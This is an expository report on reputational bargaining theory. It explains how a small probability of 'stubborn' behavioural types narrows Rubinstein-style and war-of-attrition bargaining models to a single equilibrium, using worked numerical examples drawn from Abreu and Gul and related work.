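# Behavioural ("crazy") types in reputational bargaining: what they add to the analysis and what they cost in rationality

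## Why bargaining theory has too many answers, and where stubborn types came from

Reputational bargaining is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In its models, two people must divide something, and each suspects that the other may be too stubborn ever to give way. Economists call such a player a behavioural type or a crazy type. Adding a small chance that a player is this type can reduce a model's many possible outcomes to one. Economists disagree about whether this explains how people divide things or merely builds the answer into the assumptions.

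### Dividing a surplus

Two players have a surplus of 1 to divide, such as the gap between the most a buyer would pay for a house and the least its owner would accept. They get nothing until they agree, and both are impatient. Player 1 discounts future payoffs at rate r₁ and player 2 at rate r₂, so a share x that player 1 receives at time t is worth x·e^(−r₁t) to her at the start. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, half the surplus a year from now is worth about 0.45 today.

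Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that this simple problem is hard because there is "no resting place" in the range. Every division in it leaves both sides better off than no deal, so whatever division they are discussing, at least one of them would have settled for less, and the other knows it.

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only her own. Myerson (2009) gives the usual justification in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, and the prediction would fail. This argument is strong when a game has one equilibrium, but it gives no reason to pick one when there are many. Suppose both players write down a demand at the same moment, and each gets her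 demand if the two add up to no more than 1; otherwise both get nothing. Half each is an equilibrium. So is 0.9 and 0.1, because a player who expects the other to write 0.9 can do no better than write 0.1. The same is true of every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 1.

Some equilibria also depend on empty threats. Suppose player 1 can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Player 2 may threaten to refuse anything under 0.6, but if offered 0.3 she would accept, because refusing would leave her with nothing. Theorists rule out such equilibria by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's plan is the best one from every point of the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach.

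### Rubinstein's answer, and what it hangs on

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed that impatience and the ban on empty threats are together enough to produce a single division, provided the players take turns. Player 1 makes an offer, player 2 accepts or refuses, and after a refusal they wait a time Δ before player 2 makes an offer of her own, and so on without limit. Write δ₁ = e^(−r₁Δ) and δ₂ = e^(−r₂Δ) for what one unit in the next round is worth to each player now. In equilibrium, whoever makes the offer gives the other exactly what the other could get by waiting one round. If player 1 keeps x when she proposes and player 2 keeps y when she does, then

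1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, which gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

As offers become more frequent and Δ shrinks towards zero, x approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). In this limit, known as the Rubinstein split, each player's share is the other player's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If player 1 discounts at 5 per cent and player 2 at 10 per cent, player 1 gets two thirds. The players agree at once, so they lose nothing to delay.

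Changing only the bargaining protocol, the rules on who may make offers and when, also changes the split. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, considers a protocol in which player 1 makes two offers in a row before player 2 makes one. By the same reasoning as before, player 1 exploits her opponent's impatience twice in each cycle and suffers from her own once, so her share becomes 2r₂/(r₁ + 2r₂). With equally patient players that is two thirds, compared with one half under strict alternation. If player 2 instead makes three offers in a row after player 1's two, player 1's share drops to two fifths. These shares are already the limits for very frequent offers, so shortening the time between offers doesn't remove the protocol's effect.

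This is awkward because someone watching a real negotiation seldom knows its exact rules, and often there aren't any. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of the field, lists the dependence on unobserved rules as a standing criticism of Rubinstein's approach, though it also cites a 1993 model by Perry and Reny that supports his predictions for players who choose when to make offers. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), the central paper on stubborn bargainers, objects more broadly that a marginal feature, slight impatience between offers, determines the whole outcome. Abreu and Gul concede that the same complaint applies to their own theory, in which a slight chance of irrationality determines the outcome.

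### Private information makes matters worse

Rubinstein's players know everything about each other, but in most negotiations each side knows something the other can only guess at, such as how much the buyer wants the house. Game theorists represent this private information with *types*. One type of buyer might value the house at 10 and another at 6. In John Harsanyi's method, the game begins as if Nature had drawn each player's type from known probabilities and shown it only to that player.

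Players then use Bayes' rule to learn about each other's types from their actions. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted as observed, then rescales the results to add to 1. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer is a stubborn type who refuses every price above 5, and that an ordinary buyer would refuse a price of 6 half the time. After the buyer refuses 6 once, the probability that the buyer is stubborn is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 per cent. After a second refusal, it is about 31 per cent.

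In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, each player's plan must be the best one from every point onward given her beliefs, and her beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For instance, if a seller asks 6 in the third round, 6 must be her best price given what she learned from the first two refusals.

The condition "wherever the rule applies" leaves some beliefs undetermined. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed move, so it can't be used after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, and the theorist has to choose a belief instead. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which uses a closely related concept called sequential equilibrium, describes its own choice of such beliefs as "somewhat arbitrary" and points out that some other choices would have destroyed the equilibrium.

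The problem of too many answers is less severe when only the buyer has private information and only the seller makes offers. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, works through a case in which the good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller would ask 0.5 if she could commit to one price, but without that commitment she is tempted to cut the price after each refusal, and the buyer knows this. If a unit next round is worth 0.99 now, in the simplest equilibrium she opens at about 0.09, and the opening price falls towards zero as offers become more frequent. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. It requires some restrictions on strategies in cases like this one, but it gives a definite prediction.

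When both sides have private information and both can make offers, the theory no longer predicts a single outcome, because every offer also signals something about the person making it. Suppose the buyer, who values the house at either 10 or 6, is expected to offer 4 but would like to try 3. If the seller would treat any unexpected offer as proof that the buyer's value is 10, and would then hold out for about 5, the buyer does better to offer 4. The seller is deterred in the same way. If she asks for more than expected, the buyer concludes that her costs are the lowest possible and refuses to give way. Similar beliefs can also support prices other than 4.

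Fanning and Wolitzky describe this as being "punished with beliefs". They report that such threats can support anything from no trade at all to the most efficient trade that private information permits. Theorists have tried to narrow this range with refinements, which are extra conditions on what players may reasonably believe after a surprise. But it is hard to agree on what is reasonable, and some natural-looking refinements paradoxically imply that nobody ever trades.

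### Schelling's obstinate man

Schelling thought the outcome of pure bargaining depended on tactics, above all on giving up one's own freedom to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If she says that $16,000 is her limit, the seller has no reason to believe her. So she makes an enforceable bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more. Now $16,000 really is her limit, and the seller must either accept it or lose the sale. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then spent five years seeing it used in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

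He also noticed that some people can commit themselves without a bet. A sophisticated negotiator, he wrote, may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. He also imagined a cult whose members regard the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, only members can commit themselves by saying the words. If not everyone knows, an outsider may gain by saying them too, which is very nearly the later theory of stubborn types.

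Formal models of Schelling's idea take two approaches. Some make commitment a move in the game. A recent example is Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), where commitment comes from the cost of making concessions. Reputational models allow only offers, acceptances and refusals as moves, but make players uncertain whether their opponent can back down.

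### The papers of 1982

The technique for handling that doubt came from outside bargaining theory. Kreps and Wilson studied a chain store that might enjoy fighting new competitors. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, allowed a small doubt about whether the firm follows some simple behavioural rule. The four then wrote *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), which has the clearest example of the technique.

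In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* > 1 and the other player gets *b* < 0. Rational players who know which round is last and have no doubts about each other defect throughout. Defecting gives a higher payoff in the last round whatever the other player does. Nothing in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. In experiments, people commonly cooperate for a while and earn more.

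Now suppose player 2 thinks there is a small probability q that player 1 can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A rational player 1 can imitate tit-for-tat, but if she ever departs from it, she reveals that she is rational. The backward argument then applies, and both players earn nothing from then on. Betraying a cooperative opponent therefore earns her at most a, and only once.

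Imitation brings more if enough rounds remain. With n rounds to go after a round in which she cooperated, player 2 can secure at least qn + b by cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting afterwards: with probability q she meets tit-for-tat and collects n, and otherwise she loses b at most once. From this Kreps and colleagues work out a floor for the rational player 1 as well. If she cooperates now she gets at worst b this round and at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a over the rest. Comparing that with a, she keeps up the imitation whenever

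n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

With a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 52 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a rational player 1 behaves exactly like tit-for-tat for roughly the first 950. The total number of rounds in which anyone defects also has a ceiling, which depends on q but not on the length of the game. (The bounds are loose.)

The result depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also try a milder one, in which a player might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting the other. If only one player might have this preference, both still defect throughout. If both might, lasting cooperation is one equilibrium but is no longer guaranteed.

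A small change to a model, such as this small probability of tit-for-tat, is a *perturbation*. Here it overturned a unique but implausible prediction. Perturbations can also remove equilibria from a game that has too many, and this second use attracted bargaining theorists. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, show both effects with a firm that might be a type that always exerts high effort for its customers. Roger Myerson brought the method to bargaining in a 1991 textbook, with one player who might insist on a fixed share for ever. Abreu and Gul allowed for stubborn types on both sides and many different demands, and found a single equilibrium that hardly depends on the bargaining protocol.

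The literature calls these players "commitment", "behavioural", "inflexible", "insistent", "obstinate", "irrational", "stubborn" or "crazy" types. This report uses *behavioural type* for a player who follows a fixed plan whatever the incentives, usually "demand this share and never accept less". A *rational type* maximises her expected discounted payoff and may imitate a behavioural type to do so. A player's *reputation* is the probability her opponent currently assigns to her being a behavioural type. Mailath and Samuelson caution that the line between fixed plans and unusual preferences is not sharp, since a theorist can often describe the same player as someone who prefers following the plan to anything else.

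Defenders of behavioural types argue that negotiators almost always have a slight doubt about whether their opponent is flexible, and that this doubt is a sounder basis for prediction than a guess about the order and timing of offers. Critics answer that the models get a single outcome by assuming the stubbornness that a theory of bargaining ought to explain. Others respond to this criticism by trying to derive the stubbornness from rational choice or evolution.

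## How a small chance of stubbornness leaves a single equilibrium

Suppose two players are dividing a surplus of 1. Player 1 demands a₁ = 0.6 and player 2 demands a₂ = 0.7, which add up to more than the surplus. From now on each can only wait or concede, and a player who concedes takes what the other's demand leaves. Player 1 gets 0.6 if player 2 concedes and 0.3 if she concedes herself. For player 2, the corresponding shares are 0.7 and 0.4. Both discount at 10 per cent a year, and both get nothing if neither ever concedes.

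This is the *concession game* at the centre of Abreu and Gul's theory. Real negotiators can also lower their demands, but Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, doing so is nearly equivalent to conceding. The game is a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give in and delay hurts both. John Maynard Smith introduced such games in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied them to price wars and bargaining.

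### The game without stubborn types

If both players are certainly rational, there is more than one equilibrium. In one, player 2 concedes at once and gets 0.4, while player 1 plans to wait for ever and gets 0.6. In another, the roles are reversed. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that these are equilibria because a player who threatens to fight for ever never has to carry out the threat if the other side quits immediately.

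Subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats, doesn't narrow the game to a single equilibrium. Suppose player 2 plans to concede at any moment the game is still going. Then however long it has lasted, player 1 does best to wait an instant longer, and so never concedes. Since player 1 will never concede, player 2 does best to concede immediately. Both plans are optimal from every point onward, and the same is true with the roles swapped.

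Between these extremes lie equilibria in which each player is unsure when the other will give in. Let λ₂ be player 2's *concession rate*, the probability per year that she gives in, given that nobody has yet. Player 1 can take 0.3 now or wait for a short time dt. Waiting costs her the interest on 0.3, which is 0.1 × 0.3 × dt. It also brings a chance λ₂dt that player 2 concedes in the meantime, which would raise player 1's share by 0.3. She is indifferent when 0.03 = 0.3λ₂, so λ₂ = 0.1. For player 2, waiting costs the interest on 0.4 and the possible gain is again 0.3, so λ₁ = 0.04/0.3, or about 0.133. In general

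λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1) and λ₂ = r₁(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

The denominator is the overlap between the two demands, which is also what a player gains when her opponent gives in first.

Each player's concession rate depends on her opponent's discount rate, not her own, because it has to keep the opponent indifferent between conceding and waiting. If player 2 were more likely to concede, player 1 would wait, and if player 2 were less likely to, player 1 would concede immediately. The players don't have to randomize deliberately, because player 2's rate can describe player 1's beliefs about when player 2 will concede.

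The players' indifference determines everything except what happens at time 0. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, work out all the equilibria of such games for very general payoffs. The only restriction they find at time 0 is that the two players can't both concede with positive probability, so one of them may concede then with any probability. With an infinite horizon and exponential discounting, this leaves a continuum of equilibria.

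The players' expected payoffs differ a great deal across these equilibria. If nobody concedes at time 0, each player is willing to concede straight away, so player 1 expects only the 0.3 she would get by conceding, and player 2 only the 0.4. If instead player 2 concedes at time 0 with probability c₂, player 1 expects 0.3 + 0.3c₂ and player 2 still expects 0.4. Player 1 can therefore expect anything from 0.3 to 0.6 and player 2 anything from 0.4 to 0.7. These ranges run from what each player gets by conceding to what she demands, so the theory adds little to the demands beyond showing that at least one player gets her minimum.

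The equilibrium with no concession at time 0 has another defect. If player 1 becomes more patient, player 2 concedes more slowly, and player 1 still gets only 0.3. The more patient player may well concede faster. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, wanted a theory in which the weaker player concedes at once, and got one by assuming that each player might be following a specific "irrational" strategy.

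### Adding a player who never gives in

Now suppose each player has a small prior probability of being a behavioural type, who never concedes. This probability is z₁ for player 1 and z₂ for player 2. Each player knows her own type and both priors.

Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that player i has conceded by time t. Since a behavioural type is certain to be still holding out at t, Bayes' rule gives player i's reputation as

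zᵢ(t) = zᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ(t)).

A player's reputation for stubbornness rises for as long as she holds out. It rises faster the more likely a rational player was to have conceded by then, because holding out is stronger evidence that she can't concede.

Three properties now determine the equilibrium. The first, which also holds in the game without stubborn types, is that at most one player concedes with positive probability at time 0. Suppose player 2 does so. If player 1 also conceded at that instant, she would at best share the surplus under some tie-breaking rule, getting 0.45 if the overlap were split equally. She does better to wait, because a moment's delay loses her almost nothing and gets her 0.6 whenever player 2 concedes.

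After time 0, both players concede at the constant rates λ₁ and λ₂ until concessions stop altogether. To show this, Abreu and Gul rule out lumps and pauses. If player 2 conceded with positive probability at exactly year 5, player 1 would refuse to concede just before then, because waiting slightly longer might win player 2's concession. Player 2 would then gain nothing by waiting through that interval and should have conceded at its start. So no such lump can occur at year 5 or at any other date after 0.

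Neither player can pause, for a similar reason. If player 1 never conceded between years 5 and 6, player 2 wouldn't concede then either, because conceding at year 5 would be better. Whoever was due to start conceding again at year 6 would then also do better to concede at year 5. Both players therefore concede gradually, without a break, until the end. For that to happen, each must be indifferent between conceding and waiting at every moment, and this condition gives the rates already derived.

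The remaining property, which is new, is that both reputations must reach 1 at the same finite time. Only rational players concede, so the probability that player i has conceded can never exceed 1 − zᵢ. At a constant rate of concession, it would reach 1 − zᵢ after a finite time, and anyone still holding out from then on would certainly be a behavioural type. Suppose player 1's reputation reached 1 first. A rational player 2 would then know that player 1 will never concede, and would concede immediately. This would put a positive probability of concession on a single moment, and player 1 would have stopped conceding shortly before to wait for it, so neither reputation can reach 1 before the other.

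Abreu and Gul credit this kind of simultaneous ending to Kreps and Wilson's analysis of two firms that both have reputations to defend. This condition removes the continuum of equilibria. Concession rates after time 0 are fixed, so the rates at which reputations grow are fixed too. Only the probability that one player concedes at time 0 can still adjust, and only one value makes both reputations reach 1 at the same time.

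If player i concedes with probability cᵢ at time 0, her reputation at a later time t is zᵢe^(λᵢt)/(1 − cᵢ). Without any concession at time 0, it would reach 1 at

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ.

The player with the larger Tᵢ is the slower one. She has to concede at time 0 with just enough probability that, if she turns out not to have conceded, her reputation jumps far enough to catch up by the end. The other player can't concede at time 0 at all, since only one of them may, and an initial concession by the faster player would only make her faster. Calling the earlier of the two times T, the slower player's probability of conceding at once is

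cᵢ = 1 − zᵢe^(λᵢT).

These plans are an equilibrium because neither rational player can gain by changing her own. Given how her opponent behaves, she gets the same expected payoff from conceding at any moment after 0 and up to T. Conceding later is worse, because by then her opponent is certain never to give in. Abreu and Gul's first proposition is that with one behavioural type on each side, this is the only sequential equilibrium of the concession game.

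The argument fails if both priors are exactly zero. The probability that a player hasn't yet conceded can then shrink towards zero forever, so there is no date by which rational players must have finished conceding, and no requirement that both finish at the same time. Both reputations stay at zero whatever happens, and the equilibrium conditions no longer determine c₁ or c₂. Even priors of one in a million restore the finishing date and make the equilibrium unique.

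### The example worked through

Let both priors be 0.01. At a concession rate of 0.133, player 1's reputation would reach 1 after 34.5 years without any initial concession. Player 2's would take 46.1 years at her rate of 0.1. Fanning and Wolitzky describe this as a race in which the loser needs a head start. Player 2 is losing, so she must concede at time 0 with probability

c₂ = 1 − 0.01 × e^(0.1 × 34.5) ≈ 0.68.

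That is the probability as player 1 sees it, averaged over both types of player 2. A rational player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.69. If she doesn't, her reputation jumps from 0.01 to about 0.032, and each player starts waiting for the other to concede.

| Years without a concession | Player 1's reputation | Player 2's reputation | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
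| 10 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.234 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.0003 |
| 34.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Plotted over time, both reputations would stay near 0 for the first ten years and then climb steeply. Player 2's is higher until the end, but player 1's grows faster and catches up just as both reach 1. On a logarithmic scale, the curves would be straight lines with slopes of 0.133 for player 1 and 0.1 for player 2. The long time span is less absurd than it looks, because very few negotiations get far into it. Two thirds end immediately, and half of the rest end within three years.

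Player 1 expects 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.505. Player 2 expects 0.4, because the loser of the race always expects exactly what she would get by conceding at once. Without behavioural types, player 1's payoff could have been anything between 0.3 and 0.6. The pair (0.505, 0.4) was already among the possible payoffs, and until year 34.5 the players behave as in one of the old equilibria. The small chance of stubbornness therefore selects one of the existing ways of bargaining.

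### Which ingredient does the work

Private information about how much the prize is worth does not leave a single equilibrium. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, consider two players who fight over an object, each knowing only her own value for it. Fighting lowers each player's payoff by 1 per unit of time. If values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, there is an equilibrium for every positive number γ, in which player 1 with value v holds out for γv²/2 units of time and player 2 with the same value holds out for v²/(2γ). When γ is 1, either player with value 2 holds out for 2 units of time. When γ is 3, player 1 with that value holds out for 6 units and player 2 for only two thirds of one. The players' values and beliefs don't determine γ, so the continuum of equilibria remains.

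The exponential example lacks an opponent who would fight for ever whatever the other player did. Such an opponent needn't be irrational. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) studies two firms that each wait for the other to leave a market, without knowing the other's costs. With some probability a firm's costs are so low that staying in for ever is its best plan whatever its rival does, and this is enough to make the equilibrium unique. Uniqueness depends on the possibility that a player will never give in, whatever the reason.

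A change that leaves a single equilibrium need not involve types of player. Myatt gets this result from any one of three small changes to the war of attrition with private values. In the first, each player has a small chance of being unable to quit when she tries to. In the second, the winner's loss from fighting depends partly on how long she had planned to fight, not just on how long the fight lasted. In the third, there is a time limit, after which chance decides who gets the prize. Under each change, a player loses something by planning to fight for ever, whereas the extreme equilibria relied on her being able to threaten this at no loss to herself.

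Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that under two of these devices, the same equation determines which type of player 1 quits at the same moment as which type of player 2. In one, each player has a probability ε of being someone who never quits. In the other, the winner gives up a fraction ε of her own planned fighting time in place of the same fraction of the loser's.

I think it follows that uniqueness on its own is weak evidence for the behavioural-type story.

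A small penalty on planned waiting can also leave a single equilibrium, without any stubborn types in the model. Pęski (2021) openly uses stubborn types to pin down the equilibrium in a related bargaining model. The case for preferring stubborn types to other devices has to rest on whether negotiators really wonder if the other side can back down, and on whether the resulting predictions make sense.

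### What makes a player strong

The predictions do make more sense than those of the equilibrium without any initial concession. Player 1 wins the race if T₁ is smaller than T₂, and substituting the concession rates turns this into

(ln z₁/ln z₂) × (r₁/r₂) × (1 − a₂)/(1 − a₁) < 1.

A player is therefore stronger if she is more patient, has a higher prior probability of being stubborn, or demands less. Changing one number at a time in the example shows how much each factor matters.

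| Change to the example | Who may concede at once | Probability | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Player 2 | 0.68 | 0.505 | 0.40 |
| Player 1 discounts at 5 per cent | Player 2 | 0.94 | 0.583 | 0.40 |
| Player 1's prior is 0.05 | Player 2 | 0.91 | 0.572 | 0.40 |
| Player 2's prior is 0.05 | Player 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.537 |
| Player 2 demands 0.55 | Player 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.460 |

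Patience helps player 1 by slowing the growth of player 2's reputation. If player 1 discounts at 5 per cent instead of 10, she loses half as much by waiting, so player 2 needs to concede only half as fast to keep her indifferent. Holding out is then weaker evidence that player 2 is stubborn. Player 2's reputation therefore grows more slowly and falls further behind player 1's, so she has to concede at the start with a higher probability. Player 1 gains from this, whereas in the old equilibrium player 2's slower concessions made patience worthless.

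A player with a higher prior probability of being stubborn needs less time to convince her opponent that she is. In the example, player 2 would need the same time as player 1 if her prior were about 0.032. At 0.05 she needs less, so player 1 becomes the one who may concede at once. The equilibrium is unique once the priors are given, but they are hard to measure. With fixed demands, a modeller who is unsure whether a prior is 1 or 5 per cent is also unsure which player may concede at once.

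A player can do better by demanding less. If player 2 asks for 0.55 instead of 0.7, player 1 can get 0.45 by conceding instead of 0.3, so player 1 loses more from each year of delay. Player 1 will then wait only if player 2 is more likely to concede, which makes player 2's failure to concede stronger evidence that she is stubborn. The smaller overlap between the two demands speeds up both players' concessions in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect who wins. Player 2's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.46. This gives rational players a reason to imitate moderate types when they can choose among several demands.

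A higher prior probability of being stubborn can stop being an advantage when a player has more than one opponent. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) let a central player bargain publicly with two others at once. She is stubborn either in both disputes or in neither, so conceding to one opponent reveals that she is rational, and she must then concede to the other too.

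Suppose each dispute is over a surplus of 1, and whoever concedes gets 0.4 while the other gets 0.6. The prior probability of being stubborn is 0.02 for the central player and 0.04 and 0.01 for her two opponents. In two separate negotiations, she would expect 0.4 from the stronger opponent and 0.5 from the weaker one, who would concede at once half the time. When the disputes are linked, the stronger opponent at first only waits. The central player's own waiting now delays two settlements, so she loses twice as much from delay, and the weaker opponent has to concede twice as fast to keep her willing to wait. That opponent's reputation therefore grows twice as fast and no longer needs an initial boost from the chance of immediate concession. On Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas, nobody concedes at time 0 and the central player's total expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

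### A single outcome can be a wasteful one

In the original example the two payoffs add up to 0.905, so the players lose almost a tenth of the surplus to delay. The loss is this small only because the players are unequal and player 2 usually gives in at once.

Suppose instead that both players demand 0.7, discount at 10 per cent a year and are equally likely to be stubborn. The race is a tie, so neither concedes at time 0. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.075 a year, and half of all negotiations last longer than four and a half years. A rational player is willing to concede immediately, so her expected payoff is the 0.3 she would get by doing so, compared with 0.5 from an immediate equal split. If both players demand a, the expected payoff is 1 − a.

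Abreu and Gul put the total loss at slightly more than 2a − 1, which is 0.4 here. Nearly all of it comes from rational players who pretend to be stubborn, wait for years and then settle on terms that were available on the first day. Failed negotiations add very little because they occur only when both players are behavioural types, which happens once in 10,000 times with priors of 0.01.

Making stubbornness rarer doesn't reduce the waste as long as both demands stay at 0.7. Even if each player has only a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, the race is still a tie and each rational player still expects 0.3. Without behavioural types, the same game also has equilibria in which one player concedes at once and nothing is lost. The small chance of stubbornness eliminates those and leaves only the most wasteful equilibrium.

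## The case for stubborn types: one outcome whatever the bargaining rules

The concession game has a single equilibrium, but players can only wait or give in, and they waste much of the surplus if the demands are badly chosen. Defenders of behavioural types can prove that bargaining with frequent offers and counter-offers works almost exactly like the concession game. They can also show that the waste usually disappears when stubbornness is rare, and that players with enough demands to choose from reach the Rubinstein split without following Rubinstein's rules.

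Abreu and Gul start with what is left to divide after market forces and outside options have had their effect. Nothing obvious determines how people split this remainder, so Abreu and Gul think any theory that predicts a split must rest on some small feature of the situation. They prefer a slight doubt about the opponent to Rubinstein's slight impatience because the doubt can grow into near certainty while the opponent holds out, which makes its large effects less surprising.

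### Why a player known to be rational gives in

Suppose player 2 is certainly rational, but with probability 0.01 player 1 is stubborn, meaning she always demands a share of 0.6 and never accepts less. Roger Myerson showed in his 1991 textbook that if the players alternate offers quickly enough, player 1 can expect at least about 0.6, almost without delay. This holds for any positive probability of stubbornness and any discount rates. If player 1 discounts at 20 per cent and player 2 at 10 per cent, the Rubinstein split gives player 1 only a third, and a 1 per cent chance of stubbornness raises her share to about 0.6.

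Fanning and Wolitzky call this the reputational Coase conjecture. The stubborn type takes the place of the lowest-value buyer, whose valuation sets the price in the original conjecture. David Kreps had conjectured the same result in 1990 and expected it to hold under any bargaining protocol.

The proof begins by showing that player 2 can't refuse for ever. Let both players discount at 10 per cent a year, and suppose player 1 keeps insisting on 0.6. Player 2 can accept and take 0.4 now. If she refuses and player 1 is still insisting 20 years later, the best player 2 can hope for is the whole surplus at that point, which is worth 0.135 today. Let p be the probability that player 1 insists for all 20 years. Even if player 1 would otherwise hand over everything at once, refusing is worth at most

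(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.135,

and this is less than 0.4 unless p is below about 0.69. Player 2 will therefore refuse for 20 years only if she sees at least a 31 per cent chance that player 1 gives way in that time. If player 2 refused through 13 such periods, the probability of player 1's insisting throughout would have to be below 0.01. But it can't be, because player 1 is stubborn with probability 0.01 and a stubborn player 1 always insists. Player 2 must therefore accept within 260 years.

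This limit is very loose, and the rest of the proof reduces it to zero. Let T be the latest date at which player 2 might still be refusing. Suppose T stayed above one year however frequent the offers were. One year before T, player 1 can get 0.6 within a year by insisting, which is worth 0.543 to her at that point. She won't settle for less, so player 2 can expect at most 0.457.

Player 2 could wait until a tenth of a year before T. By then player 1 needs to insist for only a few more weeks, and player 2 can hope for at most 0.406, which is worth 0.371 after the discount for waiting. This is less than the 0.4 she could have had by accepting. If q is the probability that player 1 gives way in the meantime, waiting makes sense only if

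q × 0.457 + (1 − q) × 0.371 ≥ 0.4,

so q must be at least about a third.

The same reasoning applies between a tenth and a hundredth of a year before T. Both the most player 2 can gain and what she loses by waiting are about ten times smaller, so she again needs about a one-in-three chance that player 1 gives way. Each step cuts the probability that player 1 is still insisting to about two thirds of what it was. After twelve steps it would be below 0.01, which is again impossible. T must therefore approach zero as offers become more frequent.

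The argument works only if player 2 can end the game within each of these shrinking intervals. In this example, the twelfth interval ends about 30 microseconds before T. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and this proof gives no useful estimate of how quickly real negotiators would have to exchange offers.

### From offers and counter-offers to a concession game

Suppose again that both players may be stubborn, with player 1 demanding 0.6 and player 2 demanding 0.7. If player 2 lowers her demand to 0.65, she reveals that she is rational, because no behavioural type would do this. Player 1 may still be stubborn, so Myerson's result applies, and player 2 will soon get about 0.4. She could have had that by accepting player 1's demand at the start.

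Revealing rationality is therefore nearly the same as conceding when offers are frequent, so a player who has made her demand only has to decide whether and when to give in. Several earlier papers had assumed that bargainers could only hold out or concede, whereas Abreu and Gul derive this from a game in which players can propose any division.

Their model also avoids the threat that an unexpected offer will lead the opponent to form unfavourable beliefs about the player who made it. Such threats support many outcomes when players have private information about values. Sanktjohanser (2025) points out in *Optimally Stubborn* that these threats have no effect on behavioural types, who have no choices to make and keep making the same demands. A rational player can therefore always make those demands without surprising anyone. If she does something no behavioural type would do, her opponent can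 only conclude that she is rational.

Pei notes that reputation models of repeated interactions other than bargaining often allow a wide range of outcomes when both sides are patient. Abreu and Gul explain why bargaining is different. Once both players have revealed that they are rational, the game has only one equilibrium from then on, so neither can threaten the other with a worse one. The first player to reveal her rationality can also do so by accepting the other's demand, which ends the game before anyone can punish her.

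Abreu and Gul state the result in their fourth proposition for one behavioural type on each side, with demands that add up to more than 1. They consider a sequence of bargaining games in which offers become more and more frequent. Far enough along the sequence, each player has at least one chance to make an offer in every interval of a given length, however short. The equilibrium outcomes of these games, meaning both the agreed division and its date, converge in distribution to the outcome of the concession game. In the earlier example, player 2 concedes almost at once with a probability close to 0.68 under any protocol with sufficiently frequent offers by both players.

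With stubborn types, the outcome is the same whether the players alternate offers, make them simultaneously or follow an irregular schedule. Wolitzky notes that one player may even make offers a hundred times as often as the other. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, the outcome depends on how quickly each player can make a counteroffer. If two players are equally patient, but player 1 takes five seconds to make an offer after refusing one and player 2 takes ten, player 1 gets two thirds of the surplus. Her share stays the same if both players become a thousand times faster, because only the ratio of the two delays matters. Abreu and Gul point out that the same ratio matters in Perry and Reny's model, where players choose when to make offers but must leave a minimum time between them.

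The players' discount rates still matter, because they determine the concession rates. When each side has several possible demands, it can also matter who announces a demand first. Abreu and Gul say that a similar convergence result holds in that case, provided the same player moves first in every game in the sequence. They defend this restriction by arguing that making the first demand is a real event in a negotiation, unlike the difference between a five-second and a ten-second pause. This seems fair, but it means that the claim that the rules don't matter applies only after the players have made their opening demands.

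### Choosing what to demand

A model with one possible demand on each side explains little about how people divide a surplus, because the modeller has already chosen the demands. Abreu and Gul therefore allow many behavioural types, each with its own demand. Player 1 announces a demand, and player 2 either accepts it or announces one of her own. A rational player can announce any type's demand. If the two demands are incompatible, the concession game begins.

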